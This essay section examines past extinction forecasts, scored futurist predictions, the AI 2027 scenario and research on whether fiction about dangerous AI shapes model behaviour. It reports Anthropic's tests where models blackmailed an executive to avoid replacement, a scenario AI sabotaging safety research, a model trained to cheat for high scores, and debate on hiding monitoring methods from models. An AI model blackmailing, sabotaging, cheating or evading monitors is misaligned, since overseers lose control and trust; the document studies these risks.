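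A counterexample in a story shows that a rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. That depends on how engineers build machines.

### Extinction fears that came to nothing

Wells suggested that octopuses or ants, among others, might replace humanity. In 1910 some people feared that poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's Comet would kill everyone. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, mainly as a basis for discussion. It puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines at the top of his list.

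A sceptic can argue from the record of people who issue warnings, which is a better argument than claiming that survival so far proves we are safe. Intelligent people have repeatedly described a plausible way for humanity to die out, other intelligent people have failed to find the mistake, and the disaster has not come. So a new argument of the same kind deserves little confidence, even from somebody who can't say what is wrong with it.

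The failure of past predictions of extinction is weak evidence against new ones, partly because nobody could ever observe a correct one. Imagine a thousand planets that each face ten independent dangers, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction. About 107 planets will still have inhabitants after all ten, and the survivors on each will be able to list ten prophets of doom who were wrong. On another thousand planets, where the ten dangers were imaginary, people will have the same list. Bostrom concludes more generally that our ancestors' survival is poor evidence that they were hard to kill.

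The reply is weaker than it looks. If both groups of planets existed, about nine in ten of the planets with a list would be in the harmless group, so the list may be some comfort after all. Philosophers disagree about whether to count this way, and Bostrom calls the subject methodologically very complex. Many warnings also failed for reasons unrelated to lucky survival. The nanomachines, for example, never appeared, which counts against the people who expected them.

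Bostrom also argues in *Existential Risk* that the age of our species is little reason for optimism about new technologies. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that they are unlikely to kill everyone in the next hundred years, but we have no such record with new technologies.

The fears that passed also did so for different reasons. The gas in the comet's tail was far too thin to hurt anyone. Physicists worked out that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Damage to the ozone layer was real, and governments restricted the chemicals that caused it. Nuclear war remains possible. Each danger works in its own way, so an error about comets is no evidence about software. The sceptic can fairly answer that the prophets were bad at judging how dangers work. Researchers can try to measure how bad they were.

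### Scoring three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction and they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

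Arb spent about eight weeks on the project. It gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. Contractors marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Arb offered critics $5 for every entry they persuaded it to change. The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead, and the percentages exclude the ambiguous ones.

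| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right out of seventeen.

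Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky finds Asimov quite impressive, and argues that if off-the-cuff guesses do this well, people should take careful modern forecasts about AI seriously.

A score of half right is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, but far fewer predictions as detailed as Asimov's. Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark and that readers have to judge the difficulty for themselves. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov's score falls to 35 per cent and Clarke's to 40. Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing at the time that AI could make this the most important century in history.

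The study is also of limited use for judging early warnings because Arb left out fiction, so "Runaround" and *2001* did not affect the scores. Asimov's success with telephones is evidence that a thoughtful person can foresee some technology fifty years ahead, but it is weak evidence on whether he, or anyone, could foresee what machines would do to humanity.

### Remembered hits and remembered misses

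Without a complete list of a forecaster's predictions, the forecaster's reputation depends on which ones people remember. Suppose a thousand writers each make ten predictions, and each prediction has a 10 per cent chance of coming true. One or two of the writers will get at least half right by luck. Magazines will interview the successful writers about the future, and nobody will check the others' records.

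To its credit, Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* begins with a failed prediction. Asimov liked to tell people about his story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would ever reach the summit. By the time the story came out, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached it.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions face similar dangers. Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. Karnofsky reports two outside assessments of forecasts Kurzweil made in 1999. The assessors rated about as many of the forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They rated 52 per cent of the forecasts for 2019 flatly false.

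Failed forecasts can also get too much attention. Muehlhauser (2016) examined early forecasts of human-level AI for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and then the original texts. He confirms that some pioneers were much too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how optimistic they were. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". However, Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

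Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, another pioneer, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In context, Simon expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work and dealing with customers. This defense is limited, because comparative advantage only determines which jobs it pays to automate, and Simon still thought machines would be technically able to do every job.

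A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is the best evidence that not everybody was overconfident. Only 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, while 32 per cent expected them in twenty to fifty years and 42 per cent thought they would take longer. I. J. Good was more optimistic than most of them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, about fifteen years later than his earlier date.

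It is sensible to write predictions down with dates before anyone knows the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* scores such predictions one at a time. It gives a rating of "mostly false" to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Even a dated prediction can be hard to score, because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and Musk did not say which tasks would count.

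### AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story

The best-known recent attempt to combine forecasting with storytelling is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its main authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster. They called it a story they hoped would "rhyme with reality", and said they were highly uncertain.

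In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and China steals its leading model. During 2027, its AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. Readers can choose between two endings. If the company keeps racing, AI systems gradually come to run everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down for a few months, it aligns its AI, with some luck.

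In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed Lifland about these choices. Lifland said that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. That is a good reason to write one, but the same effect misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The authors know that the details are unlikely. For instance, they had to give their AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalls thinking it had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being the right one. They added numerical forecasts in a side panel and in appendices, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that stories contain no probabilities.

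Lifland also described a difficulty that works in the opposite direction from the ten likely steps. If some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening every month, an author who always writes the most likely next month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over three years is about 67 per cent, so a story made entirely of likely months is calmer than those years would probably be. The authors wanted to include some extraordinary events, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few, though critics can point to each one as implausible.

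They considered the racing ending more likely, but added a second because they were afraid that giving only one would make them seem more certain than they were. They then tried for some time to write a happy ending in which two or three months was not enough to solve alignment. Everything they wrote seemed unrealistic, because they could not find a believable way for governments in the story to wait long enough. Fiction is useful here because an author who has to fill in each step finds out where a plan is missing one. Their failure is still only evidence about what a few people could imagine, and another team might have found a way.

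The scenario also drew credibility from Kokotajlo's successful 2021 forecast of the following five years. *Introducing AI 2027* appeared on the blog of Scott Alexander, who also rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging. The post says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," then immediately retracts this and lists some misses, such as a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but many people made forecasts about AI in 2021, and his became famous after it had done well.

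### Marking their own work

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the part of the story set in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario's jump to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves the jump to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

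The average hides large differences in how individual predictions turned out. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for making predictions that could fail and for publishing the results, which few of the futurists before them did. They still had to make choices that an outsider might have made differently:

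- **The average.** Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent and taking the median gives 84. They preferred a method that gives about 65, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. The reason is sensible, and the choice does not flatter them.
- **The graph.** On the length of programming task that AI can complete, progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in their model but only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. An outside examiner might have held them to the graph that readers saw.
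- **The starting point.** They had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. As the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools made programmers slower. Much of the shortfall on this measure therefore comes from correcting the start, not from slow progress afterwards.

The predictions without numbers are easier to grade generously. The authors marked as broadly accurate their prediction that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, though it is hard to imagine a 2025 in which that was clearly false. One reader complained that they had predicted "frequent" model updates without saying how often. The authors did concede that the race between American companies was closer than they had expected, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

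Using a single figure for pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, so it can show that events are running late but not that they are taking a different course. The events of 2025 were also the easy part to predict. The scenario is a warning because of its predictions about what AI systems will want and whether people will be able to stop them, and revenue figures do not test those. Critics can count the 2030 massacre as a failed prophecy if it doesn't happen, but nobody would survive to confirm the prediction if it did.

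Having outsiders score forecasts does more to make the scoring fair than to show what the results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a wider group of forecasters, who had expected higher scores than AI systems achieved, and concluded that this gave the group as a whole little reason to change its views. It notes that people can expect human-level AI to come late for two reasons. Some think test scores will rise slowly, while others expect them to rise quickly but doubt that they mean much. People with the second view can agree with every number in Lifland's spreadsheet and still think he expects human-level AI decades too early.

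## Stories about dangerous AI as training data

Stories about dangerous AI may influence how AI behaves, because developers train language models on huge collections of text that include those stories. The collections also include film reviews, fan discussions and research papers about machines that deceive people. Some researchers therefore worry that warnings about AI could help to bring about what they describe.

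### How a model might learn from villains

Once pretraining has taught a model to continue text, developers give it a description of itself as an AI assistant, usually in text the user doesn't see. To continue from there, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and most of what it has learned about that comes from people writing about AI. Suppose the text then describes an engineer who is about to shut the assistant down. In many stories that begin this way, the AI fights back, so a model that continues the pattern will fight back too. Skill at predicting what comes next is enough to produce this behavior, even if the model has no wish to survive. If developers have connected the model to an email account, the messages it writes can actually be sent.

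In 2025, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the power-seeking theorem, gave the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" to the hypothesis that text describing badly behaved AI makes models trained on it behave badly. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls it "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real and would matter a great deal if research confirmed it.

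Models can apply to themselves things they have only read. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements including that a company called Latent makes the chatbot Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident while Anthropic was training Claude 4. The model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own earlier research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of that work. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The Claude 4 case is the most direct example from a commercial model, but the text came from researchers rather than novelists.

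Turner also finds it suspicious that the misbehaviour of real models so closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may find only what they look for. A science fiction writer who commented on the article preferred the first explanation, citing instrumental convergence. On this argument, a machine with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off, whether or not its training data included stories about HAL. To settle this, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same, because observing finished models cannot show which explanation is right.

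### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by commercial standards. The first model received ordinary text, mostly from the web. The second received text from which a filter had removed discussion of AI. The other two received the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

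The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and podcasts. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

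The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. In the tests after post-training, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The fourth row shows an extra model that was given the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of its training before post-training.

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
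|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the ordinary model did not do much better than the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Adding bad examples throughout raised its score on the article questions by only six points, to about the level of chance, and made no difference on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

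Timing seems to matter as much as content. The model that saw bad examples only at the end received about a tenth as many as the model that saw them throughout, but it still chose the misaligned action far more often than chance. After post-training, however, the model that had seen bad examples throughout was safer than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If they are right, removing all depictions of dangerous AI from the training text could backfire. They say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

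The good examples still helped after post-training, with a score of 9 per cent against 34 for the ordinary model. But the safety part of this post-training mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests, not to avoid deception or the pursuit of power, so it was a weak test of what later training can do. OLMo 2, an openly published model of about the same size trained without these documents, scored 8 per cent on the same questions, so something else in its training worked at least as well as the good examples.

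### What the filter removed

The fall from 45 to 31 per cent does not show the effect of removing science fiction alone, because the filter was much broader. It flagged about 9 per cent of the documents used in pretraining. It excluded any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, or that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous". It removed a news report of a public meeting about military AI, and a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a course on networking. Technical terms from machine learning were among the most common triggers. Nobody has yet measured the effect of removing only the fiction.

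Tice and colleagues also tested the effect of adding stories about good AI to the training data. In one collection they put kind AI companions into old novels, such as Huckleberry Finn. These stories helped far less than the documents written for the test. The researchers point out that stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a novel to an AI laboratory. The successful documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents about good AI for each article question. The results on the textbook questions answer part of this objection, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, and they cover much the same dangers.

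The models in this experiment only picked answers and took no actions. The researchers trained each model once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they could not check how much the results would vary by chance. The good behaviour was also easy to undo. After further training on a narrow set of harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, all the models began to give alarming answers on other subjects. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs and then on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

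### The blackmail tests

Larger models had already behaved in ways that closely resembled fiction. In tests published in 2025, Anthropic had AI models manage email at an invented company. Each model was named Alex and told to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace it that afternoon with a system that had the opposite aims, and that Kyle was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

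The best-known figure from these tests is 96 per cent, the share of 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in one text-based version of the scenario. In that version, the model faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's. Under the same conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a rate of 96 per cent, GPT-4o had a rate of 15 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle. The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", which would be a much broader failing, because all 100 of Claude Opus 4's runs used the same scenario.

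Anthropic had deliberately ruled out the decent options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that any replacement for Kyle would agree with him. None of the models misbehaved in this way when there was neither a threat to the model nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic also knew of no such case in real use.

The models may have continued the text as a thriller, since it contained a secret affair, a deadline and a machine that had found out about both. But Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which seems to count against this explanation. A model that was only playing a part might be expected to play it more freely in a test. However, a model that suspects a test may also behave better because it thinks it is being watched, so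 this result does not show which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's explanation

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave the company's own explanation for the blackmail. They had considered whether some part of Claude's later training had accidentally encouraged it. They now think the main problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. They believe that in this kind of unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves.

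Anthropic's researchers have indirect but reasonable evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that safety training had improved a particular character without changing the model's general picture of AIs, but it does not show where that picture came from. The researchers write that the model "most likely" learned it from science fiction. They did not test this by training a model without science fiction, so it is still a guess that such stories taught Claude to blackmail people.

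They did show that new stories can help. They had a model write clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and then trained models on them. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI reasoned, set boundaries or dealt with its own mistakes. Although the stories were not about blackmail, training on a combination of them and other documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in the largest experiment of this kind. The improvement from this sort of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

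Training without any stories also reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first tried thousands of examples in which an AI resists a temptation similar to the ones in the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, did about as well as the best of these examples. If advice to users can prevent blackmail as effectively as fiction can, the success of the stories is weak evidence that earlier stories caused the misbehaviour.

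Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure exactly what made their stories work. They believe it mattered that the stories showed psychologically healthy AIs, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. They ran most of the experiments on smaller Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, which received the improved training, never used blackmail in these tests, but they say this doesn't guarantee how it would behave in situations the tests don't cover. They also don't expect stories to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

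### Rules for robots from 824 works

Fiction about bad machines can also be used to write rules for AI behavior. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the important decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, which were mostly novels, films and television series but included 95 scientific books. For each decision the model described the situation, suggested better and worse alternatives, and wrote rules that would have prevented the bad choices. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

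Three human raters judged only a small part of this, 264 answers to 51 questions from six works that include *R.U.R.*, "Runaround" and *The Terminator*. The main results use the 189 answers on which the raters completely agreed, which are probably the easy ones. The fictional machines' decisions matched the raters' views 21.2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without any rules, and up to 95.8 per cent with a written constitution.

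The 95.8 per cent score in the main results came from a version of Asimov's Three Laws that a model had amended to deal with ethical problems. The original Laws and the single instruction to do what is best for humanity each scored 91 per cent. Part of the gain over 79.4 per cent may also come from the wording of the question. With a constitution, the model was asked whether an answer broke the rules, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is desirable.

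The rules drawn from the 824 works were more useful when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Its score fell to 23.3 per cent without rules and to 45 per cent with the amended Three Laws, but stayed at 92.3 per cent with a set of 128 rules from fiction. After ten rounds of amendments, these rules were as long as a short novel, but some of them had badly needed amending. One rule derived from *R.U.R.* forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception that Čapek's Radius could have used to justify the robots' revolt.

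Sermanet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis and make the paperclip scenario unlikely, since a model with broad knowledge evidently understands that people don't want to become paperclips. But the thesis is about which goals a capable machine could have, and the model in their study only judged answers. Models in the blackmail tests acknowledged the ethical objections to blackmail and still carried it out.

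The benchmark counts against the crudest version of self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that could recall the plots of hundreds of stories still rejected most of what their villains did, so knowing a bad example is not enough to make a model follow it. Self-preservation was also a fairly rare motive in the stories. A language model labelled the reasons for the machines' bad decisions, and attributed about 5 per cent to self-preservation and 15 per cent to misunderstood instructions. A model that imitated science fiction as a whole would be more likely to misunderstand its instructions than to try to preserve itself. However, this count gives an obscure novel as much weight as *2001*, although people have written far more about HAL than about most fictional computers.

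### Should writers stop?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has often heard that people shouldn't publish frightening stories about AI because the stories could make AI more dangerous. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The reply also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats to get high scores. The model did cheat more, but later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

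This is a good argument for situations that post-training covers. A reader objected that in other situations a model may fall back on characters from pretraining, which is what Kutasov and colleagues now think happened in the blackmail tests. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of differences in pretraining text persisted through post-training, at least in small models. The AI Futures Project probably underestimates how much pretraining matters, and it has a stake in the answer because it publishes alarming scenarios.

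Its other main argument, that a single story is a tiny share of the training data, is stronger. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens. The model that was given bad examples throughout its training received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, equivalent to more than 40,000 novels, and its score on the article questions rose by six points. A very famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people quote and review it for decades. But stories like HAL's are already online, and they will stay there even if an author stops writing about dangerous machines today.

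Developers have far more control than novelists over how stories affect a model, and they can use it without novelists having to stop writing. Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from a first batch of stories totalling about the length of a hundred novels, because they could choose what the model saw after pretraining. Developers can also filter the original training text, or label stories about harmful AI as bad examples. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problem text, whereas a model can learn from labels to recognise similar unlabelled stories.

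Avoiding the subject of dangerous AI would also have drawbacks. The good documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The researchers could write these documents and the test questions only because other people had already described what might go wrong.

The case for caution is stronger for technical research. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that developers should filter discussions of the measures they use to catch misbehaving models out of training data, because an AI that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would be more likely to make a mistake that people noticed. Researchers who publish transcripts of deceptive models could also release them in a form that developers can easily exclude, since transcripts of that kind were involved in the clearest known case of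 a commercial model picking up a bad character from its training data.

Writers who want to help could add their own stories, and one organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for fiction about good AI. It is uncertain whether such stories would help, since results were poor with Huckleberry Finn but better at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project objects to relying on any of this for a superintelligence. It compares this to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything ever written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley.
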